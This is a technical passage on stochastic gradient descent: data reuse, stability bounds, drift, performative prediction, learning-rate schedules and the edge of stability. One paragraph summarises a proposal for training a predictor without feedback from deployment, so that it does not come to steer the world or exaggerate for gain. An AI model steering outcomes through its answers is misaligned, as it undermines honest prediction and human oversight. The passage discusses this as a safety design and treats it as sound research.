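In the running example, the bias is (θ − z̄) − (θ − μ) = μ − z̄. It averages to zero over all possible data sets, but a run uses only one, so every pass repeats the same bias. The average squared bias is σ²/n. With σ = 1 and 100 numbers, the bias is typically about 0.1 in size, and SGD with decaying steps converges to z̄, whose excess error is 0.005 on average. Making a hundred passes over the same numbers does not change that figure, whereas using 10,000 fresh numbers would lower it to 0.00005.

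With steps of 1/t, the estimate is the mean of every number used so far, counting repeats. After K complete passes over these numbers, each has been used K times, so the estimate is z̄, the same as after the first pass.

### How one more pass can ruin a good result

Here the bias only returns SGD to where the first pass ended, but with many parameters it can make the error much larger. Vansover-Hager and colleagues use the constant step size of order 1/√n that gives the one-pass guarantee for convex losses. They construct a problem in which a second pass with the same step size has probability one half of raising the excess error from order 1/√n to a constant that doesn't shrink as n grows.

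From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess error after T steps in total is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T

Smaller steps reduce the damage but don't remove it. The best choice, η = 1/T^(3/4), gives an excess error of order 1/T^(1/4). With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, one pass reaches an excess error of 0.01, while two passes reach only 0.08, even with the best step size for two passes. Getting back to 0.01 takes 10,000 passes.

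In the construction, each example is a random subset of a very large collection of directions, and the loss is high if the parameters point along a direction in the subset. The collection is so large that at least one direction very probably appears in none of the n training examples. Pointing along that direction adds no loss on the training set, but a new example contains it with a probability that doesn't fall as n grows. A second term in the loss moves SGD towards this direction, but only once the parameters carry information about the whole training set, as they do after a full pass. Drawing examples at random with replacement has the same effect after about n log n steps, roughly the number needed to draw every example at least once.

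The construction uses about 512 parameters per training example and a loss with kinks. The kinks are essential. For smooth convex losses, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that the average of the settings visited in T steps has an excess error of at most

(RB/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T)

if the constant step size suits T. Here B bounds the length of the gradients and R the distance from the start to the minimum of the training error. The second factor is √3 after one pass and falls towards √2 as T grows, so extra passes never spoil the guarantee. But they hardly improve it either, and the step size must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T.

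### When old examples are nearly as good as new ones

In linear regression, repeating examples can help almost as much as adding new ones. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, measure this benefit by an effective reuse rate. If K passes over N examples give the same expected error as one pass over 3N fresh examples, the rate is 3. Each run uses the best constant step size for its length.

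Yan and colleagues prove that if the curvature in every direction is above some fixed positive number, the rate is close to K when K is much smaller than log N. When K is much larger than log N, the rate levels off at a constant times log N.

The running example shows where log N comes from. With a constant step size η, the estimate depends mainly on the last 1/η numbers. The step size has to be large enough to make the starting point's influence negligible, so the best η for a run of T steps is about (log T)/(2T). For one pass over a million numbers, 1/η is then about 145,000, so most of the data has almost no influence on the result. A second pass allows a smaller step, and the estimate then depends mainly on the last 276,000 or so numbers, few of them repeats. With ten passes, 1/η would be about 1.2 million, more than the size of the whole data set, and the error is already close to that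 of z̄. For this example, the formula of Yan and colleagues gives a ceiling of (log N)/4, which is about 3.5 for a million numbers and 5.2 for a billion.

Much of the benefit of repetition therefore comes from correcting a weakness of constant steps. Yan and colleagues note that when steps decay like 1/t, the reuse rate is at most of order κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the running example κ is 1, and repetition gives no benefit with steps of 1/t.

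Repetition helps more if there are many flat directions. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, let the curvature in the i-th direction be 1/i^a. Until SGD learns that direction, it contributes 1/i^b to the error, with a > b > 1. After T steps SGD has learned roughly the first T^(1/a) directions. The remaining ones contribute an error of order 1/T^((b−1)/a), and each learned direction adds noise of order 1/N, because its estimate comes from only N examples. For a = 3, b = 2 and N = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

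| Passes | Directions learned | Error from the rest | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 215 | 0.005 | 0.022 |

One pass is too short for SGD to learn the flatter directions, although the data contain enough information to learn them. Repeated examples work about as well as fresh ones until the number of passes reaches N^(a/b − 1), which is 100 here. After that, SGD mostly fits noise. Lin and colleagues prove these rates for a step size that halves at regular intervals, as long as the model has enough parameters to represent the directions it learns.

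These results are consistent with the worst case because they assume much more about the problem. The loss is squared error, which has no kinks. The true relationship is linear with independent noise, and Lin and colleagues also assume Gaussian inputs and the power laws above. In such problems, fitting a direction too closely adds only about 1/N to the error, and SGD takes a long time to reach the flat directions. The worst-case problem has a single harmful direction, which the loss points to and SGD can reach in one pass.

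### Repeated text in language-model training

Neither theory settles what happens in a neural network, so people have measured it. Yan and colleagues recount that Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found almost no difference between up to four passes over a text collection and the same amount of fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted this formula for the effective reuse rate:

1 + 15.39 · (1 − e^(−(K − 1)/15.39))

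Four passes then help as much as 3.7 passes over fresh data, 16 help as much as 10.6, and no number of passes helps more than 16.4 fresh ones would. Other studies found less benefit from repetition, and Xue and colleagues (2023) found that repeated passes could make a model worse.

The formula gives the same rate for every size of data set. Yan and colleagues tested this by training language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens (words or pieces of words). As in their theory, K passes at first helped about as much as K times the data, and then the benefit levelled off. The number of passes before it levelled off grew linearly with log N, where N is the size of the data set. The finding that four passes are safe therefore applies to particular sizes and is not a general rule. A larger collection of similar text can probably be repeated more times.

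### A stability bound for steps of c/t

For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues bound the generalisation gap instead of the expected error. They compare two runs of SGD that use the same random order on data sets differing in a single example. If the two resulting models' losses on any example differ by at most ε, on average over the random order, then replacing a training example with a fresh one changes the average loss on the original example by at most ε. The average generalisation gap is therefore also at most ε.

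Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that no example's gradient is longer than B, and that each gradient changes at a rate of at most L. If the step sizes never increase and are at most c/t, the gap after T steps is at most

(1 + 1/(Lc))/(n − 1) · (2cB²)^(1/(Lc + 1)) · T^(Lc/(Lc + 1))

The two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs. The probability that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. Once the runs have separated, step t multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 + Lc/t, and each further use of the differing example adds at most 2cB/t. From step t₀ to step T the distance can therefore grow only about as fast as (T/t₀)^(Lc). Adding the two contributions gives

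t₀/n + 2B²/(L(n − 1)) · (T/t₀)^(Lc)

Choosing t₀ to make this small gives the bound. For L = B = c = 1, a million examples and ten passes, t₀ is about 4,500 and each term is about 0.0045. The table shows the bound for other values of c, again with a million examples and L = B = 1.

| c | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000009 | 0.000011 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 3.3 |

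A bound of 3.3 is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the number of passes is well below n^(1/(Lc)), which is about 4 for a million examples and Lc = 10.

But steps of c/t converge at the fast 1/t rate only if c times the smallest curvature exceeds ½, so Lc must exceed half the ratio of L to that curvature. A ratio of 20 already requires Lc above 10, as in the last row. A small c keeps the gap small mostly because the parameters hardly move, so the training error may stay high.

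Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' parameters grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so the bound is pessimistic. Halving the step size roughly halved this distance. When the differing example came at the first step, the networks could move apart much faster, most clearly on ImageNet. This supports the part of the proof that relies on training reaching that example late.

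### When the source drifts

Now let every example be new while the source itself changes. Suppose the mean in the running example rises by v at every step. With steps of 1/t, the estimate is the average of all numbers so far. Their average age is about t/2 steps, so the estimate lags behind the current mean by about

vt/2

With a fixed step size η, the lag grows by v per step and each update removes a fraction η of it. It settles where the two balance, at about

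v/η

A smaller η increases the lag but reduces the noise, whose contribution to the mean squared distance is about ησ²/2. Adding the squared lag and minimising gives the best fixed step size:

η = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3)

For v = 0.001 and σ = 1 this is about 0.016. The table shows the mean squared distance from the current mean.

| Step size | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|
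| 1/t | 0.25 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 1/√t | 0.017 | 0.015 | 1.0 |
| 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The 1/t schedule also reaches 0.012, at around step 126, but then gets steadily worse because the steps keep shrinking while the mean moves at the same speed. Using steps of c/t with a larger c reduces the lag to vt/(c + 1), which still grows with t. Any schedule that shrinks to zero eventually falls further and further behind a steadily moving target, although the lag grows much more slowly with 1/√t.

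When the source of examples drifts, each gradient estimate is still unbiased for the gradient of the expected error at that moment, but the expected error itself changes over time. Similarly, a running average that weights all numbers equally suits only a fixed source. If the source's mean moves, old numbers reflect an earlier mean, so the average has to discount them at a steady rate.

Sudden changes cause the same trouble. If the mean jumps at step 10,000 and then stays constant, SGD with steps of 1/t needs another 10,000 steps to cover half the distance to the new mean and 990,000 to cover 99% of it. With a fixed step size of 0.016, it needs 43 and 286 steps. Someone who notices the jump can restart the 1/t schedule, whose first step has size 1 and so discards the old estimate.

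### When predictions change the data

A source can also change because of the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends only on the parameters in use, so deploying the same model at different times gives the same distribution, unlike with ordinary drift.

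Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of parameters θ on data collected while φ is in use. When θ itself is in use, its average loss is R(θ, θ), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. Changing θ affects this risk by changing both the predictions and the data. SGD on newly collected examples accounts only for the change in predictions, because it differentiates the loss while holding those examples fixed. Its gradient is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of the performative risk, and the bias usually persists.

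Parameters θ are performatively stable if no other parameters have a lower average loss on the data that θ produces, so SGD has nothing left to correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality can't be refuted using the data it produces. Parameters are performatively optimal if they minimise the performative risk.

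A coin example from Perdomo and colleagues separates the two. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The prediction influences the coin, which actually lands heads with probability ½ + aX + εθX. With squared loss, the performative risk is

¼ − 2aθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The generalisation error has its minimum at θ = a/(1 − 2ε). SGD's gradient averages to 2((1 − ε)θ − a), which is zero at θ = a/(1 − ε). This average omits the term −2εθ, which comes from the effect of θ on the coin.

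For a = ε = 0.2, the stable point is 0.25 and the optimum is 0.33. When X = 1, the model at the stable point predicts heads with probability 0.75, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. At the optimum it predicts 0.83, while the true probability is 0.77. Overstating the probability lowers the risk from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because more extreme predictions make the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict. The stable model has a slightly higher risk but accurate probabilities, so which model is preferable depends on what the predictions are for.

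### When SGD reaches a stable point

Convergence to a stable point requires the data to respond weakly enough to the model. Suppose that every example's loss has curvature of at least λ in every direction, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, both in the parameters and in the example. Suppose also that moving θ by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times as much, where the distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If ε < λ/L, there is exactly one stable point. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that SGD then converges to it, with a mean squared distance of order 1/t, even if people deploy the new parameters after every step. The step sizes are of order 1/t, with λ − εL in place of the curvature.

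In the running example, let the mean of the source be μ + εθ. The average gradient is then (1 − ε)θ − μ, so the effective curvature is 1 − ε and the stable point is μ/(1 − ε). This point is also optimal, because the response shifts the numbers without changing their spread. The response slows SGD by reducing the curvature. At ε = 0.9 the effective curvature is only 0.1, and steps of 1/t are far too small: even without noise, 24% of the initial distance to the stable point remains after a million steps. When ε is above 1, any change in θ moves the source mean by a larger amount, so the estimate diverges.

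The alternative is to replace the model in use only after SGD has taken many steps on the data it produces. Each replacement brings the parameters close to the best response to the current data, which in this example multiplies their distance from the stable point by ε. Even for ε = 0.9, 14 replacements reduce the distance as much as the million steps with step size 1/t. In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, immediate replacement did better when the data responded weakly to the model, and delayed replacement did better when the response was strong.

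A stable point can have high performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points are at most 2Bε/λ apart, where B here bounds how fast the loss changes with the example, so they are close when the response is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems with ε above λ/(2L) in which the only stable point has the highest possible performative risk. This can happen while ε is below λ/L, so SGD can reliably converge to the model with the highest risk.

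For non-convex losses, even stability holds only approximately. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that one can then expect only a small gradient on the data the model produces. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) finds a remaining bias of order ε when the model is replaced at every step, and of order ε² with ever longer waits between replacements.

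### When no single model is stable

A stable model may not exist. Suppose the source produces 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when θ is lower. The best response to zeros is θ = 0, which makes the source produce ones, and the best response to ones is θ = 1, which makes it produce zeros again. Repeatedly retraining on the latest data therefore makes θ alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Abrupt responses like this are common wherever people act on a threshold. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff receive extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. They also recount a proof that, when responses are strong, finding a single stable model is computationally hard even if one exists and the loss is smooth and strongly convex.

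Their solution is to pick at random from the parameter settings that SGD visited. In the threshold example, SGD with steps of 1/t from θ = 1 visits 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, and converges to ½. That value is not stable on its own because it produces only zeros. But about half the visited settings produce zeros and half produce ones, and no setting does better than ½ on the combined data by more than a vanishing amount, so the random mixture is stable.

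Farina and Perdomo prove this for every convex loss with gradients no longer than B, however the data respond. If the allowed region has diameter D and the steps are D/(B√t), no fixed alternative beats the mixture, on the data the mixture produces, by more than

1.5·BD/√T

on average. For B = D = 1 and 10,000 steps this is 0.015. The proof resembles the one for convex problems with a fixed source. Its first half limits how much worse SGD can do than any fixed θ on the examples it actually received, and that holds for every sequence of examples, whatever produced them. Its second half needs each example to be a fresh draw from the source at that moment, which is still true. But the alternatives are judged only on data that the mixture produced, so some other model might do much better on data of its own making.

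### Training without a signal from consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing feedback from deployment within each training run, so that an AI system can forecast the effects of its own answers without developing a tendency to bring about particular effects. The data set must stay fixed throughout the run. The objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions must not favour a model because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. If people later observe such effects, they may add them as ordinary records to the data for a new run. These rules remove any direct reward for steering the world, including the gain from exaggeration in the coin example. They don't ensure that an answer remains correct once people react to it, so a separate program has to search for one that does,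 and there may be none. They also don't exclude a dangerous model that arises by accident. The paper's safety bound assumes that training doesn't greatly raise the share of dangerous models above their share among randomly initialised models with a similar loss. The bound doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by lack of data. Successive runs on growing data sets can still form a retraining loop. The design also assumes that the causal mechanisms behind future events already operated in the past, which rules out a source whose mechanisms drift.

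## How well the result describes the training of large networks

Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, uses most examples only once or a few times. Its gradient estimates are therefore nearly unbiased for the gradient of the expected error, as the theorem requires, before clipping and Adam change them. The other assumptions fit less well, because practitioners don't use steps of 1/t, the losses aren't smooth everywhere, and a run ends after a fixed number of steps.

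### Noise in one-pass training

In the convergence proofs, gradient noise only hinders convergence. Many researchers have nevertheless argued that it steers neural networks towards flatter minima with lower error on new data. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether noise helps in one-pass training. They varied the batch size, since smaller batches give noisier gradients, and compared runs after the same number of steps.

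| Network | One-pass data | Multi-pass data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | CIFAR-5m, five million synthetic images | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier | ImageNet, 10 passes with random crops and flips | 128,000 images |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a collection of web text | about 100 million tokens |

In multi-pass training, small batches eventually gave the lower test loss. In one-pass training, large batches were consistently ahead. Small batches still saved computation: on CIFAR-5m, they did better for a given number of examples. (The ImageNet runs only imitate one-pass training, because they repeat each image in altered form.)

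Vyas and colleagues tested whether large batches lead to a better region that noisier runs cannot reach. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512 without changing the step size. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, but some steps behind. Switching from 512 to 64 immediately raised the loss, which then followed the noisier curve for batches of 64.

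After the switch to large batches, the model's predicted probabilities also became similar to those of a large-batch model with the same loss. The difference was about as large as that between two large-batch models with different random seeds. Vyas and colleagues conclude that SGD in one-pass training takes noisy steps along the path of noiseless gradient descent.

For a parabola, they prove that the average of many SGD runs is exactly this path. The running example also shows why the loss drops so quickly. With a step size of 0.1, increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 lowers the floor of the mean squared distance by a factor of 8, and the extra noise from the small batches shrinks by a factor of 100 within 22 steps.

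These experiments support the flow argument, in which SGD tracks a noiseless path once the noise is weak enough. They cover fairly small models, and the similarity is in loss and predictions, not in the parameters.

### Step sizes with a planned end

Most large runs begin with a warm-up, which raises the step size from near zero to a peak over a small fraction of the run. This avoids damage from large early steps. Several schedules are common after that:

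- **Inverse square root.** The step size shrinks like 1/√t, as in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture of most language models.
- **Cosine decay.** The step size follows half a cosine wave down, usually to 10% of the peak. Decay all the way to zero over T steps multiplies the peak by ½(1 + cos(πt/T)).
- **Linear decay to zero.** The step size falls by the same amount at every step.
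- **Constant, then decay.** The step size stays at its peak for most of the run and falls to zero over the last part, often the last 20%. This is also called warmup-stable-decay.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, name GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 2 among the models trained with cosine decay to 10%.

Except for the inverse square root, these schedules depend on the planned length of the run. The Robbins–Monro conditions are about infinite sums, so no finite schedule can satisfy or violate them. In a run of fixed length, the steps must stay large long enough to make progress in flat directions, then become small enough by the end to remove noise in steep ones.

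The table compares schedules without warm-up over a million steps, for two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.0001. The noise variance is 1 in both directions.

| Schedule | Starting distance left, flat direction | Mean squared distance from noise, steep direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 99.9% | 0.000001 |
| 10,000/(t + 100,000) | 9% | 0.0046 |
| Constant 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.053 |
| Cosine from 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.0050 |
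| Linear from 0.1 to 0 | 0.7% | 0.00014 |

The plain 1/t schedule removes almost all the noise but hardly moves in the flat direction. The second schedule starts at 0.1 and has the ideal constant for the flat direction, but linear decay does better in both columns. Linear decay keeps the steps large for much of the run, then removes noise in a short final stretch. This requires knowing when the run will end, which practitioners usually know because they plan the amount of computation in advance.

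### Schedules measured on language models

Bergsma and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters and searched for the best peak step size for each schedule. For a model with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter, the best validation losses were:

| Schedule | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2.711 |
| Inverse square root | 2.665 |
| Linear to 10% | 2.591 |
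| Cosine to 10% | 2.590 |
| Cosine to zero | 2.574 |
| Linear to zero | 2.571 |

How far the step size fell mattered much more than the shape of the curve. Decay to zero also helped more in longer runs. At the same peak step size, the 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with 80 tokens per parameter under linear decay to zero than with 200 under linear decay to 10% of the peak, using 60% less computation. With only 2 tokens per parameter, decay to zero did worse in the 111-million-parameter model, because in such a short run the progress lost by taking small steps outweighs the benefit of reduced noise.

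Bergsma and colleagues attribute the benefit to averaging. Their optimiser, AdamW, combines Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With weight decay of strength w, step t multiplies the old parameters by 1 − η_t w and adds a new update. The parameters are therefore a weighted average of past updates, just as θ in the running example is a weighted average of past numbers. For w = 0.1 and a constant step size of 0.002, the average covers roughly the last 5,000 steps. Lowering the step size spreads the average over more of the run.

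The finished models show the effect of this weighting. Those trained with a constant step size or with decay to 10% fitted the last batches of their training data unusually closely, while those trained with decay to zero did not.

In one code base, decay to zero needed a larger peak step size, and Bergsma and colleagues had to switch to more precise arithmetic to make that work. They also expect this schedule to be a poor choice when data are scarce.

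Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared loss curves with a bound that Defazio and colleagues proved in 2023. The bound covers SGD on convex functions that may have kinks, and it applies to the last parameter setting. If R is the starting distance from the minimum, B bounds the length of the gradients and the peak step size is ideal, the excess error after T steps is at most

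C · RB/√T

For T = 100,000, their formulas give C ≈ 3.6 for a constant step size, 2.7 for a step size held constant and then decayed over the last 20% of the run, and 2 for linear decay. As T increases, C keeps growing like the square root of log T with a constant step size, but levels off with either kind of decay.

The bound, plotted over a training run, closely resembles the validation loss of a language model with 210 million parameters. Both fall slowly while the step size is constant and drop sharply once it starts to decay. The bound also gives a best peak step size about twice as high for cosine decay as for a constant step size followed by decay, in line with experiments. A standard bound on the best setting visited so far doesn't reproduce these curves.

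Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose step sizes in advance:

- If the best peak step size for decay over the last 20% is known, the formulas put the best one for linear decay at about twice that value. Experiments with a 124-million model agreed almost exactly, and the switch lowered the final loss from 2.966 to 2.954.
- To extend a run from 50,000 to 100,000 steps, the formulas call for multiplying the constant step size by 0.525 in the added part. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01, which would otherwise have taken about 6% more training.

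These predictions succeeded, so the resemblance is unlikely to be chance. But the bound is for SGD on convex functions, while the language models were trained with AdamW and have non-convex losses. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the convex theory fits so well. They found similar curves when training an image classifier on ImageNet using SGD with momentum, so the agreement doesn't depend on AdamW.

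Mertikopoulos and colleagues ran an early test of the same idea in 2020, a cooldown experiment on CIFAR-10 that used actual 1/n steps. Each cooldown started from a saved copy of the constant-step run, so only the later step sizes differed. But the runs reused their data many times, so the lower training loss is weak evidence about the expected error.

### Loss that settles before the gradient vanishes

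The theorem implies that the gradient tends to zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, checked this for a 101-layer image classifier on ImageNet and for Transformer-XL, a language model, on WikiText-103. In both cases the loss stopped improving although the gradient had not vanished. They explain this through the distribution of the weights, which can settle while the weights keep moving.

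In the running example with a constant step size, the average expected error settles while θ never stops moving. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence of a stationary point. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) extends stability analysis to such runs, so that a bound on the generalisation gap doesn't require the weights to converge.

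If the step size decays linearly to zero, the parameters stop moving when it reaches zero, wherever they are. Their stopping therefore does not show that they have reached a local minimum.

Many runs also end while the loss is still falling. In experiments by Schaipp and colleagues, the loss was dropping by 0.01 every 6,000 steps late in the constant-step-size part of a 100,000-step run, and every 14,500 steps in a 200,000-step run. Bergsma and colleagues cite the Chinchilla finding that training on about 20 tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least computation. People stop there because a larger model would make better use of further computation, whether or not the gradient is close to zero.

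In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) prove that networks combining weight decay with normalisation layers have almost no stationary points. Normalisation divides a layer's signals by their overall size, so multiplying the weights before it by a positive constant doesn't change the network's output. The gradient of the prediction loss therefore has no component along the vector of those weights, while the gradient of the weight-decay penalty points along it. The two can't cancel unless the weights are all zero, where the normalisation is undefined. In practice, networks add a small constant to the divisor, which allows stationary points to exist, but only where the signals are tiny and the curvature is very large.

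### The edge of stability

The one-step inequality guarantees descent only for step sizes η below 2/L. This limit is exact on a parabola with curvature λ, because a noiseless step multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηλ|, so the distance grows once λ exceeds 2/η.

Neural networks often train at this limit. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts the 2021 finding by Cohen and colleagues that, under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness (the largest curvature at the current parameters) rises until it reaches 2/η and then stays near that value. The training loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over long stretches.

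Ahn and colleagues reproduced this with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. They used a step size of 2/30, for which the limit on the sharpness is 30. The loss fell in the long run with ReLU or tanh units, but training diverged without these nonlinear units. The tanh network also diverged at a step size of 2/10.

They also measured the change in training loss at each step, divided by η times the squared length of the gradient. With small steps this ratio settled near −1, as expected when curvature has little effect. With large steps it fluctuated around zero, so the one-step inequality no longer explains the progress. Training was still faster with the larger steps.

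A network with one hidden unit shows how a run can survive steps above the limit. Its loss is

(θ₁ tanh θ₂)²

which is zero along the line θ₂ = 0. The curvature across that line is 2θ₁². Ahn and colleagues started at θ₁ = 13 and θ₂ = 0.01, where this curvature is about 338, with a step size of 2/150. The limit was therefore 150, and θ₂ overshot the line by more and more at each step. But whenever θ₂ is not zero, the gradient also reduces θ₁, which lowers the curvature. The run ended at a minimum with sharpness close to 150. Meanwhile, the levelling-off of tanh kept the overshoots from growing without limit.

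With mini-batches, SGD can move away from a minimum at a step size for which full-batch descent converges, because the curvature differs from batch to batch. Suppose the curvature is 0 or 20 with equal probability and the step size is 0.15. The average curvature is 10, below the limit of 13.3, so full-batch descent converges. SGD multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 or −2 with equal probability, so the distance typically grows.

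For SGD, Andreyev and Beneventano therefore proposed a different measure called Batch Sharpness, which is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. They found that it settles at 2/η, while the sharpness of the full training loss stays lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* offers an explanation for this gap. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists a dozen studies that found sharpness near the limit and describes corrections for batch size and momentum.

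*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that an oscillating loss alone doesn't show that SGD is at this limit. In the running example with a step size of 0.1, the curvature is 1, well below the limit of 20, yet noise keeps the loss oscillating forever.

Reducing the step size η raises the curvature limit 2/η, which should eventually bring a run back to where the smoothness argument works. But the curvature can rise too: Schaipp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, which found that it increases during the final decay. If the curvature stays bounded, it will be below the limit once the steps are small enough, but a run of fixed length may end before then.

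### Smoothness and kinks

No single smoothness constant L can cover all parameter settings of a typical network. Even for two weights and the loss (uw − 1)², the curvature along u is 2w², which has no upper bound. A local constant is enough if the parameters stay in a bounded region, but smoothness may still vary a lot. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, measured smoothness while training NanoGPT, a small language model, and found large differences between layers. A bound that grows with the length of the gradient matched the measurements better than a constant did.

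ReLU units, which output max(0, x), also create kinks where the loss has no gradient. The usual replacement for the gradient is the Clarke subdifferential, which *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) describes. At a kink, this set contains the limits of the gradients at points approaching the kink, and all weighted averages of those limits. For |x| at zero, the nearby slopes are −1 and 1, so the set contains every number from −1 to 1. A point counts as stationary if its set contains zero.

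This is weaker than having a zero gradient. The function −max(0, x) is flat to the left of zero and has slope −1 to the right. Its subdifferential at x = 0 is the interval from −1 to 0, which includes 0, so the point counts as stationary even though the function decreases immediately to its right.

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, proved a convergence result for SGD with these generalised gradients on a very broad class of functions. The graph of each function must split into smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way, a property called Whitney stratifiability. The class includes the training losses of all popular network architectures. With Robbins–Monro steps, suitable noise and bounded parameters, every point that the parameters approach infinitely often is almost surely stationary in the Clarke sense. The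 proof follows the flow argument, but allows a set of velocities at each kink. Because the pieces fit together regularly, the loss falls along every path of this flow until the path reaches a stationary point.

This argument has a gap when applied to expected error. *Convergence of a Stochastic Subgradient Method with Averaging* (2019) points out that, for ReLU networks, averaging over infinitely many possible examples can destroy Whitney stratifiability. The paper relies instead on a weaker form of differentiability, which averaging preserves. Averaging can also help by removing kinks, as it does for the loss |θ − z| when z has a continuous distribution.

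### Minima at infinity

Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This loss is zero only if the probability is exactly 1, which no finite scores can produce. For example, the earlier classifier loss ln(1 + e^(−θ)) has no minimum at any finite θ.

The expected error has this problem, a minimum at infinity, only if the model can predict the labels with certainty. If one label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, raising θ lowers the loss on the first label but increases it on the second, and the expected error has its minimum at θ = ln 9, or about 2.2.

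Text often has several plausible continuations, which favours finite scores. But in a fixed training set, a long passage usually occurs only once, with one recorded continuation. A large enough model trained for many passes over the set can keep lowering the training error by making its scores more extreme, even where the expected error is lowest at finite scores.

The theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis still applies to smooth losses without a finite minimum, but the theorems of Mertikopoulos and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues don't.

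Weight decay can restore a finite minimum. For example, adding 0.0005θ² to ln(1 + e^(−θ)) gives a minimum at about θ = 5.2. But in a network with normalisation layers, the same penalty can remove the stationary points, by the argument of Ahn and colleagues.
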